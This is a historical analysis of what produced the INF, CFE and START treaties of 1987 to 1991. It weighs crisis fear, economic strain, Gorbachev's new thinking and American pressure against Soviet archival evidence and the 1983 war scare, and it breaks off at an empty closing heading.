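# Gorbachev's new thinking or fear of nuclear war: what produced the arms treaties of 1987–1991

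## What did the three treaties do, and what needs explaining?

Between December 1987 and July 1991, the United States, the Soviet Union and their European allies signed three treaties that wound down much of the military confrontation of the Cold War. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty) abolished a whole class of nuclear missiles. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty) set equal limits on the tanks, artillery, armored vehicles, aircraft and helicopters of the American-led NATO alliance and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) cut the long-range weapons that the two superpowers could use to strike each other's homelands. Earlier nuclear agreements had mostly capped arsenals near their existing size, but these treaties required governments to destroy weapons and let foreign inspectors verify the destruction.

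Historians agree on most of what happened but disagree about why. Some credit Gorbachev's convictions as a reformer. Others point to the state of the Soviet economy or to American firmness, and still others to a fear of nuclear war that had grown through the early 1980s.

### The terms

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers and gave each side three years to destroy them, along with their launchers and support equipment. By May 1991 the two countries had eliminated 2,692 missiles, according to the narrative in the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Between The United States Of America And The Union Of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1987). The treaty did not cover missiles on ships and aircraft or the British and French arsenals, and it let both countries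 keep the warheads. Gassert, Geiger and Wentker, in *The Reward of a Thing Well Done Is to Have Done It*, put the banned missiles at only 3 to 4 percent of existing nuclear arsenals.

The Soviet Union gave up 1,846 missiles, more than twice the 846 given up by the United States, according to the National Security Archive (2019), a research group that publishes declassified records. The gap in warheads was wider because the 654 Soviet SS-20s, mobile missiles with a range of about 5,000 kilometers, carried three warheads each, or 1,962 in total, while the American missiles carried one apiece. The gap was widest at shorter ranges. The Soviet Union had deployed 387 SS-12 and SS-23 missiles, while the United States had 170 old Pershing IAs, all undeployed and on American soil, according to the data exchanged by the two sides and presented in Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty*.

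Sixteen NATO members and six Warsaw Pact members signed the CFE Treaty in Paris on 19 November 1990. It covered the land between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains, where each alliance could keep 20,000 tanks, 20,000 artillery pieces, 30,000 armored combat vehicles, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters. The Federation of American Scientists' *Anatomy of the CFE Treaty* also lists limits for any single country, such as 13,300 tanks. Because the Pact started with far more weapons, it had to destroy more to reach the same limits, an arrangement known as asymmetric cuts. The Congressional Budget Office calculated the cuts in a memorandum printed with the *Statement of Ambassador R. James Woolsey*, the chief American delegate to the talks. The Pact had to destroy over 34,600 weapons, more than 30 percent of its holdings. NATO had to destroy about 3,700, or 6 percent, not counting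 the East German weapons it had just inherited through German unification.

These figures cover the whole Pact. The Soviet Union alone declared 20,694 tanks, so the single-country cap required it to cut roughly 7,400. But Soviet commanders had been moving equipment out of the area before anyone signed. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Soviet diplomats said the army had destroyed, exported or converted more than 4,000 tanks since 1989 and sent another 8,000 to Asian units or to depots beyond the Urals. The declared totals therefore understate how much armor left the European theater and, if anything, exaggerate the treaty's role in the withdrawal.

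George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev signed START in Moscow on 31 July 1991. The Arms Control Association's *START I at a Glance* gives the main ceilings for each side as 1,600 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, and 6,000 "accountable" warheads, of which no more than 4,900 could be on ballistic missiles. The accountable total could be lower than the real one, because a bomber that carried only bombs or short-range missiles counted as one warhead however many weapons it held. In *Statement of Robert D. Reischauer* (1991), the director of the Congressional Budget Office told senators that the United States could keep over 10,000 real strategic warheads under the treaty, and that START took both arsenals back only to their 1982 levels.

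START was also the least lopsided of the three. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. and Soviet/Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces* lists 10,563 counted American warheads and 10,271 Soviet ones in September 1990, so both sides had to cut a little over two-fifths of their warheads. The Soviet Union, however, gave up half the warheads on its SS-18s, the heaviest missiles in either arsenal, and the United States had no comparable missiles to cut.

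| What each side had to give up | Soviet Union (INF, START) or Warsaw Pact (CFE) | United States (INF, START) or NATO (CFE) |
|---|---|---|
| INF: missiles of intermediate range (over 1,000 km) | 889 | 677 |
| INF: missiles of shorter range (500–1,000 km) | 957 | 169 |
| CFE: tanks | 13,191 (40%) | 3,615 (16%) |
| CFE: artillery | 6,953 (26%) | 118 (1%) |
| CFE: armored combat vehicles | 12,949 (30%) | 0 |
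| CFE: combat aircraft | 1,572 (19%) | 0 |
| CFE: attack helicopters | 0 | 0 |
| START: counted warheads above the ceiling | 4,271 (42%) | 4,563 (43%) |

The number of missiles each side gave up is a crude measure of the bargain, though. American Pershing II missiles in West Germany could reach Soviet targets in less than 15 minutes, while the Soviet missiles that the INF Treaty removed could not reach any part of the United States except Alaska. Gorbachev later wrote, in a passage that Gassert and colleagues quote, that the treaty had "removed a pistol held to our head." The treaty may therefore have left Moscow safer even though it gave up 1,846 missiles in exchange for 846.

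### The people and the sequence

Gorbachev led the Soviet Communist Party, and so the country, from March 1985. Eduard Shevardnadze was his foreign minister until the end of 1990. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev headed the General Staff, the professional planning body of the Soviet armed forces, from 1984 to 1988 and then advised Gorbachev. Reagan was the American president from 1981 to January 1989, when his vice president, Bush, succeeded him. George Shultz was Reagan's secretary of state from 1982.

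The main events ran as follows.

- **December 1979:** NATO answers the Soviet SS-20s with a "dual-track" decision. It offers negotiations, and plans to station 108 Pershing IIs and 464 cruise missiles in Western Europe from December 1983.
- **November 1981:** Reagan proposes the zero option: no new American missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union scraps its own intermediate-range missiles. Talks on these weapons follow in Geneva, and talks on long-range weapons begin in 1982.
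- **March 1983:** Reagan announces the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI, or "Star Wars"), a program to build defenses against ballistic missiles.
- **23 November 1983:** Soviet negotiators walk out of the Geneva talks on intermediate-range missiles as the first American missiles arrive in Europe.
- **January 1985:** Shultz and the Soviet foreign minister of the day, Andrei Gromyko, agree to resume. The talks reopen in March, the month Gorbachev takes power.
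- **October 1986:** Reagan and Gorbachev meet at Reykjavik and come close to sweeping cuts. Gorbachev insists on "the package", meaning that the two sides settle intermediate-range, strategic and space weapons together, and the meeting ends without a deal.
- **February 1987:** Gorbachev offers a separate INF agreement. In July he accepts the worldwide elimination of both intermediate- and shorter-range missiles, and in December he signs.
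- **March 1989:** The CFE talks open in Vienna. The Berlin Wall falls that November.
- **November 1990 and July 1991:** The CFE Treaty and then START complete the set.

### The puzzle

For years Moscow had turned down terms like these, and sometimes terms more favorable to it. At the start of the Geneva talks it opposed any American intermediate-range missiles in Europe and wanted British and French forces to count toward the Western total. The historian Kieninger describes a compromise that the two chief negotiators, Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky, sketched privately in July 1982. It would have allowed each side 75 launchers in Europe, ruled out Pershing IIs, and let the Soviet Union keep up to 90 SS-20s in Soviet Asia. Moscow rejected it in September, and Washington didn't much like it either. The deal would have left the Soviet Union with 225 warheads in Europe and spared it the weapon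 it feared most. Five years later Gorbachev got rid of the Pershing IIs, but he made far larger concessions than the ones his predecessors had refused.

Soviet positions also changed on other issues. In 1986 Gorbachev stopped asking for compensation for the British and French missiles. Soviet governments had long treated foreign inspectors as licensed spies, but the National Security Archive's documents show that in April 1987 he offered Shultz more extensive inspections than the Americans were ready for. In the CFE Treaty he accepted equal ceilings without any cut in NATO's navies, and conservative officers thought he had conceded too much, as the Arms Control Association's *The Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty and the Adapted CFE Treaty* notes. START placed no limits on missile defenses, the issue over which Reykjavik had failed. Moscow only reserved the right to exceed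 START's ceilings if Washington abandoned the existing treaty limiting such defenses.

So the main thing to explain is a change in Soviet policy. American policy changed too, and an account that ignores this would be incomplete, but on most of the disputed terms the Soviet side moved to the American position.

### Four explanations

Crisis fear is the idea that leaders wanted a way out because they had come close to nuclear war, or believed they had. The best-known episode is the war scare of 1983. If fear drove Soviet concessions, they should cluster after frightening episodes and become rarer as the memory fades. They should first cover weapons that shorten warning time, because those can turn a false alarm into a war. Fear gives much less reason to scrap tanks. Generals should resist only mildly, since they would die in a nuclear war too. The INF Treaty fits the prediction about terms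 fairly well. The timing fits less well, because the tense autumn of 1983 ended with a Soviet walkout from arms talks and the large concessions came three or four years later.

An economic explanation starts from the defense burden, the share of national output that goes to the military. If it is right, concessions should follow bad economic news, or at least leaders' recognition of it, more or less regardless of who was in charge. The deepest cuts should come in the most expensive areas, large standing armies and new weapons programs. Opposition should come from the armed forces and the arms industry, and support from the people responsible for the budget. This explanation fits the CFE Treaty better than the other two. Missiles already built are cheap to keep, and Reischauer estimated that START would save the United States at most a few hundred million dollars a year, out of about $50 billion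 in nuclear spending. Soviet costs were different, but scrapping a few percent of the arsenal is unlikely to have rescued the Soviet budget. If economics explains the INF Treaty, it probably does so indirectly, through the calmer relations that would make larger savings possible.

Others emphasize what particular people believed. They point to Gorbachev's "new thinking", the doctrine that security in the nuclear age must be mutual and cannot be won by arms, and to Reagan's wish to abolish nuclear weapons. Gassert and colleagues judge that without Reagan's wish the INF Treaty "might never have come about." If this explanation is right, little should have changed before Gorbachev took power in March 1985, and much should have changed as he put his own officials in place. Some concessions should have gone beyond anything the other side had demanded, as the inspection offer of April 1987 did.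 Resistance should have come from the Soviet institutions that wrote the old positions, especially the General Staff, and from American officials who had never taken Reagan's abolitionism seriously.

Another explanation is American pressure. Kieninger, writing about Shultz, presents the more careful version, in which Moscow would not reduce its SS-20s until NATO had matched them. Disarmament therefore had to begin with a buildup, accompanied by an open offer to talk. If this explanation is right, Soviet concessions should follow American deployments, the final terms should resemble the American opening bid, and the resisters in Moscow should be those who preferred to answer missiles with more missiles. The terms fit very well, since the zero option of 1981 became the core of the 1987 treaty. But a Soviet leader who wanted the missiles gone for his own reasons would also have signed the zero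 option, so the resemblance doesn't prove that American pressure produced the treaty.

Timing does not show which explanation is right either. When Gorbachev took office, the Pershing IIs had been arriving for sixteen months, the economy was in trouble and the scares of 1983 were recent, so all four explanations fit what followed. Telling them apart requires knowing what Soviet leaders said to each other in private and who objected to which concession.

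### Causes that need company

Part of the disagreement comes from confusing two meanings of "cause." A necessary cause is one without which the outcome would not have happened, while a sufficient cause is enough to bring the outcome about. Oxygen, for example, is necessary for a house fire but not sufficient.

The American deployments may have been necessary for the INF Treaty, because without Pershing IIs in Germany, Moscow would have had much less to gain by giving up its SS-20s. They were not sufficient, since the Soviets immediately responded by leaving the talks. Economic strain was not sufficient either, at least at the level it had reached under Gorbachev's predecessors, who felt some of it and kept the SS-20s. The fact that neither cause was enough on its own does not show that the treaty could have happened without it.

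A cause can matter without being necessary. If fear and economic strain would each have been enough to produce the treaty, removing only one would not have prevented it, but it would be wrong to conclude that neither mattered.

The causes may also have worked together. Economic strain could have persuaded the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, to take a chance on a younger leader, whose convictions then led him to treat arms cuts as the remedy. American demands could then have determined the form of those cuts. Gorbachev himself may have acted from both fear and economic need. Svetlana Savranskaya and Thomas Blanton, whose work Gassert and colleagues summarize, write that he saw the arms race as "both dangerous for humankind and devastating for the Soviet economy."

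The mixture of causes may also differ between treaties. The Warsaw Pact was intact and Soviet troops were stationed in the middle of Germany when Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty. By the time he signed the CFE Treaty, Germany had united inside NATO, and the Pact would cease to be a military alliance within five months.

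## What do Soviet records show, and what is still closed?

Around 1990, outsiders had to explain the new Soviet arms policy mostly from speeches, the Soviet press and the visible movements of Soviet forces. Knotts (1991), in a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, traced Gorbachev's reforms to economic incentives and a changed Soviet view of international relations. These are still two of the main explanations, but outsiders then had no good way to weigh one against the other, because leaders choose which reasons to give in their speeches.

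Soviet speeches also didn't show who had drafted the proposals in them. In January 1986, Gorbachev publicly proposed abolishing nuclear weapons in stages. Savranskaya and Blanton's *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* traces the plan to Marshal Akhromeyev and a few officers of his General Staff, who had been drafting it in secret since the spring of 1985, though a reader would naturally have credited the reformers around Gorbachev. The paper relies partly on Akhromeyev's memoir, which came out only in 1992.

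Diaries, meeting notes and working papers have come out gradually since then. They are much better evidence than speeches, but a few men produced most of them, and some of those men appear in more than one collection. The sources are therefore less independent than they look.

### Gorbachev's aides

Anatoly Chernyaev, Gorbachev's foreign policy adviser, kept a diary that the National Security Archive has been publishing a year at a time. The volume for 1984 appeared in May 2024, according to the Archive's *Russia Programs Project Postings*. The diary is valuable because Chernyaev wrote it before he knew how things would turn out. On 18 January 1986, he wrote that Gorbachev seemed to have "really decided to end the arms race at all costs." In his later memoirs, he treated that month's proposal to abolish nuclear weapons as mainly military propaganda. Savranskaya and Blanton note that Gorbachev's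 reformers had by then come to distrust the plan because it came from the General Staff. The diary is clearly a better guide than the memoirs to what a well-placed reformer thought in January 1986.

The diary is a weaker guide to what Gorbachev thought. In the same entry, Chernyaev wrote that nobody would attack the Soviet Union even if it disarmed completely, and that the country could not revive under the burden of the arms race. These remarks are his own reading of a public statement by Gorbachev, whom he admired, so they are limited evidence for the economic explanation over crisis fear. The New York Times headline for Chernyaev's obituary, listed on the National Security Archive's *In the Media* page, called him Gorbachev's "vocal 'alter ego'".

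Chernyaev also took notes by hand at Politburo meetings, as did two other Gorbachev aides, Vadim Medvedev and Georgy Shakhnazarov. All three later took posts at the Gorbachev Foundation, a private institute that Gorbachev set up in Moscow in December 1991. In 2006 the foundation published a volume made up mostly of excerpts from their notes, which historians often quote because they cannot get the official transcripts. *The Final Years of the USSR*, a 2020 Wilson Center survey of the Moscow archives, reports that the notes are much shorter than the full transcripts, which average well over 100 pages and sometimes exceed 200. The excerpts include only what three of Gorbachev's allies thought worth writing down and the foundation chose to publish, so a long technical objection from a general or a factory manager could easily have been reduced to a line.

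The notes also overlap with Chernyaev's other writings. Before the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Gorbachev warned the Politburo about being drawn into "an arms race that is beyond our strength," which strongly supports the economic explanation. Holloway, in *The Soviet Preparation for Reykjavik*, takes the quotation from Chernyaev's memoir and observes that it matches the published Politburo notes. But Chernyaev was one of the three note-takers, so both versions may come from the same notepad rather than from independent records.

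### The papers of an arms-industry official

Vitaly Kataev's papers, held at the Hoover Institution in California, are a better check on Chernyaev. Kataev was an engineer from a missile design bureau who became deputy chief of the Defense Industries Department of the party's Central Committee, where he also ran a section on disarmament. He saw position papers from several ministries and kept drafts, agendas and background studies.

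Four of these papers concern Reykjavik. Chernyaev claimed in his memoir that he found the draft instructions by Akhromeyev and two senior diplomats too timid, that he urged Gorbachev to lead with deep cuts in strategic weapons instead of nuclear tests and space, and that Gorbachev mostly took his advice. Holloway compared the drafts and found that the earlier ones led with nuclear tests and space, and that Chernyaev's influence was clear in the final list of positions. An aide might exaggerate his own role in a memoir, but Kataev had no obvious reason to preserve evidence of Chernyaev's importance, so the drafts corroborate the account. They also support Holloway's view that Gorbachev and Chernyaev were able to override powerful institutions.

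Holloway cannot tell for certain which agency wrote the longest of the four papers, or where another fits in the sequence. A draft can show that a position changed without showing why. Kataev kept what reached him as a party official dealing with the arms industry, which would not have included the General Staff's private arguments.

### What the officers told the Pentagon

Some of those arguments come from retired officers. At the end of the Cold War, the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which studies long-term military competition, commissioned the defense contractor BDM to interview senior Soviet planners. The US government declassified the resulting two-volume study in 2009. John Hines, who worked on the project, printed the interview record in his doctoral thesis, *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (1995). He writes there that he turned to interviews partly because his repeated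 requests for useful Central Committee and Defense Ministry files had failed.

Hines acknowledged the dangers of interviewing old men, who forget, defend themselves and stay loyal to their former institutions. He tried to ask everyone the same questions, see each person alone, and avoid passing on what others had told him. Private interviews were hard to get at first, because in 1990 and 1991 many officials were afraid to be alone with a foreigner and came in groups. He also interviewed most of them more than once, over months or years. Akhromeyev gave him two interviews before killing himself in August 1991.

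The BDM interviews rely heavily on a few people. General Andrian Danilevich, a longtime General Staff specialist in doctrine, accounts for about 70 of the roughly 200 pages. Kataev was also interviewed, and he helped Hines arrange key meetings and decide how much weight to give different people. When the interviews agree with the Kataev papers, Kataev may therefore be the source of both.

One of Hines's main findings was that arms manufacturers had more say than the General Staff over which weapons the Soviet Union built. Staff officers had an interest in blaming the manufacturers. General Makhmut Gareev told the interviewers that the armed forces had "been taken over by the enemy" when Dmitry Ustinov, a manager from the arms industry, became defense minister in 1976. Kataev's testimony is stronger evidence because he came from the industrial side himself. He said that a few officials had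 approved the SS-20 missile without expert advice and under pressure from design bureaus and factories.

The study's biggest limitation for explaining the treaties is that it covers 1965 to 1985. It is useful for establishing what Soviet officers believed before Gorbachev, but much less useful for what happened after he took over.

The files of the other Warsaw Pact countries are far more open than the Soviet ones, and historians have used them to reconstruct the alliance's war plans. But even a genuine top-secret plan can be a poor guide to what the people who wrote it believed. One plan had Czechoslovak troops reaching Dijon, in eastern France, in nine days. At a 2006 meeting of Cold War veterans in Stockholm, which Savranskaya and Blanton describe, former officers explained that party doctrine required official scenarios to end in victory. A veteran of the Polish General Staff called the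 plans "science fiction." The allies' files also mostly reflect what Moscow chose to share with them.

### The marshal who was not in the room

Several leading participants wrote memoirs, and most had disputes to settle. Shevardnadze published his in 1991, when conservative deputies were accusing him of having conceded too much. Akhromeyev wrote his with Georgy Kornienko, a senior diplomat, and both men thought Shevardnadze had ignored the military. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington from 1962 to 1986, wrote that Reagan's belligerence had "backfired" by hardening Moscow's position. His account is evidence against the American-pressure explanation, though he had spent his career trying to keep relations with Washington stable. He also conceded that the Soviet Union's 1986 plan to abolish nuclear weapons contained some propaganda.

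The talks of April 1987 show how misleading a memoir can be. When Shultz visited Moscow that month, the Soviet side agreed to include the Oka, a new short-range missile, in the INF Treaty. Soviet officers were furious. Shevardnadze replied in his memoir that the critics should question Akhromeyev, who "sat next to the General Secretary during the negotiations about this class of weapons," and that no such decision could have gone through without the consent of the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff.

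Akhromeyev and Kornienko, by contrast, said that Gorbachev and Shevardnadze deliberately left Akhromeyev out of the discussion of short-range missiles and called him in just afterward, when the talk had moved on to strategic weapons. In their account, the next day's newspapers then made it look as if he had been there throughout.

The transcripts settle who attended, which a historian could not have done from the two memoirs alone, because they conflict and both writers had an interest in the matter. Savranskaya and Blanton checked the records of Shevardnadze's meeting with Shultz on 13 April and Gorbachev's on 14 April. In the first part of the Kremlin meeting, only Gorbachev, Shevardnadze and Dobrynin were present for the Soviet side. After Akhromeyev arrived, nobody mentioned the shorter-range missiles again. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for a late session that evening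 lists an American general and seven Soviet diplomats but no Soviet officer. That was a different meeting, so the list proves little by itself, but it is consistent with the transcripts.

The list of attendees cannot prove why Akhromeyev was missing. The claim that Gorbachev and Shevardnadze deliberately excluded him rests mainly on the accounts of Akhromeyev himself and Kornienko, who were hardly neutral. It is still very plausible, because Akhromeyev normally attended such talks and was on record against the concession. Shevardnadze may have misremembered the two halves of the meeting as one. His remark about consent is harder to explain innocently, because neither the defense minister nor the chief of the General Staff had agreed.

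If Shevardnadze were right, the generals would have accepted the most painful concession in the treaty, roughly as one would expect if a shared fear of nuclear war drove policy. The transcripts suggest instead that two politicians made the concession without their own military, which fits an explanation based on leaders' convictions much better.

### Closed archives

No outside historian has worked in the archives of the General Staff. The Defense Ministry's central archive, outside Moscow, has opened files on the Second World War and some from the 1950s and 1960s, but its collections for March 1985 to December 1991 are closed, according to the Wilson Center. The Presidential Archive, which holds the full Politburo transcripts, has never admitted scholars, and neither have the central KGB and foreign intelligence archives. In 2008 the Presidential Archive declassified five Politburo transcripts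 from 1988 and 1989 but never transferred them to a place where anyone could read them. Commercial publishers have not supplied the missing records. The 370 volumes of ministry and General Staff reports in East View's *Soviet Military Declassified* deal mostly with the Second World War or earlier.

The Wilson Center survey was nonetheless optimistic in 2020. Moscow had opened millions of pages of other Soviet records in 2015, and research on the last Soviet years had never been easier. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 ended this easy access for many foreign scholars. Bryson's *Russian History without Russia* (2025) describes younger historians turning to remote and indirect methods. In Times Higher Education's *Locked out of archives, scholars forced to study Russia from afar* (2025), historians describe a complete shutdown.

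Russian historians face new limits as well. In October 2024 the government amended its rules to let archives restrict even non-secret information if its spread might threaten the country's interests. The federal archive authority then issued a list of restricted material, but the list is itself restricted, as a lawyer complained in bb.lv's *The Russian State Archive Suspended Researchers’ Access to the Files of Victims* (2025). The known effects so far concern files on Stalin-era repression. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *In the dark* (2025) reported that only victims' relatives could now see many of them. Outsiders cannot tell whether the list covers anything from the 1980s. In September 2026 the Justice Ministry added a history journal, *Istoricheskaya Ekspertiza*, to its register of "foreign agents", according to Meduza's *Russia brands the newspaper Novaya Gazeta a ‘foreign agent’* (2026).

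The Gorbachev Foundation has continued to operate since its founder died in August 2022. It describes its reading room as open to scholars and counts more than 30,000 items in its archive, though it has not finished cataloging and digitizing them. It currently takes no foreign money. Researchers had to apply to its director on the letterhead of a university or research center, according to a 2020 entry in ArcheoBiblioBase's *Archives in Russia*. Foreigners who cannot travel to Moscow can find some documents on the foundation's website and others in American collections. New releases also continue in Washington. The National Security Archive's *Transforming the Mission*, published in August 2026, covers the Soviet military's shift to a defensive posture in Europe and draws at least partly on declassified American records.

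### Which explanations the gaps favor

The present state of the evidence probably helps the case for new thinking most, because its supporters took the notes, kept the diary and staffed an archive whose stated goals include popularizing Gorbachev's legacy. Their opponents' case survives mainly in memoirs and interviews. The General Staff's files, which are still closed, might make the officers look less obstructive. Savranskaya and Blanton argue that military planners had stopped believing in a winnable nuclear war well before 1985, but they have to rely on interviews, military journals and studies, and Warsaw Pact files. If the closed files confirmed this, part of the new thinking would turn out to predate Gorbachev's rule, and he would deserve somewhat less credit.

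Few figures are available to test the economic explanation. Researchers find very little on defense spending even in the state economic archive, which is open, so they rely on what Soviet leaders said about the burden, and those leaders fought over whether to disclose the budget. American pressure is easier to document from American records than from Soviet ones. Historians can trace what American officials hoped the Pershing II missiles would achieve, but they cannot read the Soviet General Staff's assessments of those missiles.

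Crisis fear is the hardest of the four explanations to test. If Soviet commanders really expected an attack in 1983, the alert orders and warning reports should be in the military and intelligence archives, which are still closed. The published Politburo notes begin in 1985, so they are no evidence that the fear in 1983 was slight. Nearly all the retired officers Hines interviewed said they had believed the United States was preparing a first strike, but their recollections are not enough to show that fear changed policy.

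## How much did fear of nuclear war contribute?

The scare of 1983 could have contributed to the 1987 treaty without directly producing it, by making leaders willing to consider policies they had been ignoring. Other causes would then have determined which policies they chose. Suri (2002) makes roughly this argument in *Explaining the End of the Cold War*. He borrows a scheme from James Joll, a historian of the First World War, that arranges causes in concentric circles. Suri puts the 1983 crisis at the center. The next circle contains slow changes in Soviet ideas and institutions, some dating back to Khrushchev's denunciation of Stalin in 1956. These changes began to influence policy only once the crisis had shaken old assumptions. The outermost circle is the transformation of the late 1980s, when leaders could no longer go back.

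Suri compares 1983 to 1962, when fear of nuclear war over Berlin and Cuba pushed Washington and Moscow to cooperate on the most dangerous parts of their conflict. He ranks 1983 as the second most dangerous time of the Cold War and thinks it had a similar effect. Reagan became as apprehensive as the Soviet leaders, which Suri calls a "balance of fear", and began to talk about peace. His softer language then gave Soviet reformers an opening to press for change once a healthier leader was in charge. The argument therefore depends on how frightened Moscow was in 1983, and on whether fear is what changed Reagan.

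### The alarm of 1983

On 8 March 1983 Reagan called the Soviet Union "the focus of evil in the modern world," and two weeks later he announced SDI. On 1 September a Soviet interceptor shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people aboard. Soviet commanders had taken it for an American spy plane. Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader since November 1982, privately told Dobrynin that the military had made a "gross blunder." On 26 September a new Soviet satellite system reported a mass launch of American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly dismissed it as a false alarm.

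From 2 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff practiced the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. In that year's scenario, Soviet troops invaded West Germany using chemical weapons, and NATO eventually answered with nuclear strikes on Eastern European cities. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later described an urgent telegram that reached his station on 8 or 9 November. In his account, Moscow feared that American forces might have begun the countdown to a real war.

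### How frightened was Moscow?

Many writers have concluded from Gordievsky's story that the Soviet Union nearly launched a preemptive strike. In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, Miles names Suri among the historians who accepted this, and he thinks they were all wrong. He worked in the archives of several former Warsaw Pact countries and found that the main published accounts of the scare go back to Gordievsky, and that nobody has found the telegram.

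Gordievsky linked the alarm to RYaN, a KGB project to detect preparations for a surprise attack from signs such as full parking lots at the White House, large blood drives or the mass slaughter of livestock. Miles shows that in 1983 RYaN was mostly a research project on using computers to analyze intelligence. A month before the exercise, the head of KGB foreign intelligence told East German colleagues that "central and fundamental decisions have yet to be taken" about RYaN. The KGB and its partners didn't settle the list of 292 indicators until 1986.

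His best evidence is that the Politburo seems not to have discussed Able Archer. It had held an emergency meeting the day after the Korean airliner went down. But at its first meeting after Able Archer, on 15 November, it discussed only domestic matters such as choosing members of the legislature, and on 24 November it talked mainly about the economy. Leaders who thought they had just escaped a nuclear attack would surely have mentioned it. Andropov was in the hospital and could have discussed it at his bedside, but his guards recalled no emergency visits. Gorbachev, by then in the inner circle, said the exercise never came up.

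Some of Miles's other evidence is weaker. He stresses that the Warsaw Pact ended its alert on 9 November, the day he says the exercise moved to nuclear use. Elsewhere in the same article he dates the nuclear phase from 7 November, so the two events may not have coincided. Even so, it is hard to see why frightened commanders would stand down two days before the exercise ended. He also quotes many denials from Soviet officials, including Chernyaev's "We can rule out that there was real fear of a nuclear attack." These men might not want to admit to panic, but they agree on this point even though they disagreed about much else.

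The evidence on the other side is mostly American. The National Security Archive (2025) has published a memo that Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots wrote in 1989, when he retired as head of the Pentagon's intelligence agency. In 1983, as an air force intelligence chief in Europe, he had advised against matching the Soviet alert. According to the memo, intercepted signals showed that the alert of one Soviet air army in Eastern Europe included "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons." A presidential advisory board investigated and concluded in 1990 that the Soviets had been "genuinely worried." It rejected the intelligence agencies' estimate of May 1984, which had found no Soviet fear of imminent war. The State Department printed the memo in its official history in 2021 but has since deleted it.

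The memo did not persuade Miles, who replied a month later in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (2021). His general objection, that such evidence shows what Americans believed about Soviet beliefs, is a good one. The National Security Archive also has a Soviet source, a February 1984 article in the General Staff's journal. In it, a colonel wrote that NATO's 1983 exercises were so realistic that observers had trouble telling them from preparations for an attack. He was echoing the defense minister, which a colonel would do whether or not he was frightened. Still, the article and the air army's alert together make it likely that some Soviet officers took the danger seriously, though neither is evidence of panic in the Politburo.

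Andropov himself seems to have feared war through miscalculation rather than a deliberate American attack. In July 1981, while he still ran the KGB, he told the head of East Germany's secret police that the Americans were preparing for a war they did not intend to start. In June 1983 he told Averell Harriman, a former American ambassador, that war might come about through miscalculation. The distinction between preparing for war and intending to start one may explain why most of the officers Hines interviewed said they had believed in American first-strike preparations, while General Danilevich, the most talkative of them, denied that there had ever been a war scare.

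Miles's findings therefore weaken Suri's argument less than they first seem to. A leader who expects a deliberate attack has little use for a treaty, because the attacker won't keep it, but one who fears an accidental war can hope to reduce the danger by agreement, since the other side doesn't want that war either. Suri was probably wrong about how close the world came to war in November 1983, but most of his argument doesn't depend on that claim.

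### Reagan's speech of January 1984

On 16 January 1984 Reagan went on television to call for "constructive cooperation" with Moscow, and said that both countries had an interest in avoiding war and reducing arms. The political scientist Beth Fischer calls this turn toward cooperation the "Reagan reversal" and attributes it largely to the frights of the previous autumn. Suri largely agrees.

The dates are compatible with fear having played a part. On 10 October 1983 Reagan watched an advance copy of *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed". On 18 November, a week after Able Archer ended, he wrote that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that they ought to be told Americans had no intention of attacking. On 19 November, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, a small group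 of officials discussed the need for a speech to clarify policy toward Moscow. Jack Matlock, the Soviet specialist on the National Security Council staff, began writing it that month and had a draft by mid-December. The White House then postponed the speech to January.

The diary entry is the best evidence that fear influenced the speech. But Robert McFarlane, who was national security adviser when Reagan gave it, said in 1988 that Reagan had thought the Soviets were either paranoid or pretending, and that Americans should ignore them in either case. The diary deserves more weight because Reagan wrote it at the time and drew the opposite conclusion about what to do.

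But Reagan was probably reacting to a general impression that the Soviets were frightened, not to Able Archer in particular. The entry doesn't mention the exercise. The British summary of it that the National Security Archive quotes dates from March 1984, and Miles notes that Britain did not share Gordievsky's reports systematically until he defected in 1985. Matlock partly shared Reagan's impression. In his memo of 16 December 1983, *Suzanne Massie's Suggestions*, he agreed with Massie, a writer on Russian history whom Reagan listened to, that many Soviet intellectuals were anxious about American intentions.

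Reagan's wish to negotiate was also older than the scare. A policy directive he signed in January 1983 already listed negotiation among its three tasks, though only from a position of strength and after Moscow had made the first move. His "evil empire" speech called for the eventual elimination of nuclear weapons. The State Department's historians show that Shultz and others kept pushing for more dialogue through the crises of 1983. American Foreign Relations' *Cold War Termination The reagan reversal* similarly argues, against Fischer, that Reagan was more complicated than her thesis allows and had been getting contradictory advice on Moscow since the spring of 1983.

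Others in the White House had different uses for the speech. Commenting on the draft on 7 January, Matlock's colleague Donald Fortier argued that the administration had to show a wider Western audience that it wasn't blindly anti-Soviet, partly to "resolidify support for the inevitable competition" (Fortier 1984, *Soviet Speech*). Reagan was also running for reelection, and his pollster and campaign manager wanted him to calm public fears of war. In the speech, he presented the offer as a result of regained strength, with the United States "in the strongest position in years" to deal with Moscow (American Rhetoric 1984).

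So fear probably changed the speech's tone and brought it forward, but the policy of negotiating from strength was already in place. Concern about frightened voters may have mattered as much as concern about a frightened Kremlin. The speech had little immediate effect in Moscow. Andropov was dying, and Konstantin Chernenko, who succeeded him in February, was barely well enough to govern. Reagan also kept funding SDI and the Afghan resistance, which made his talk of peace less believable.

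### Fear without a crisis

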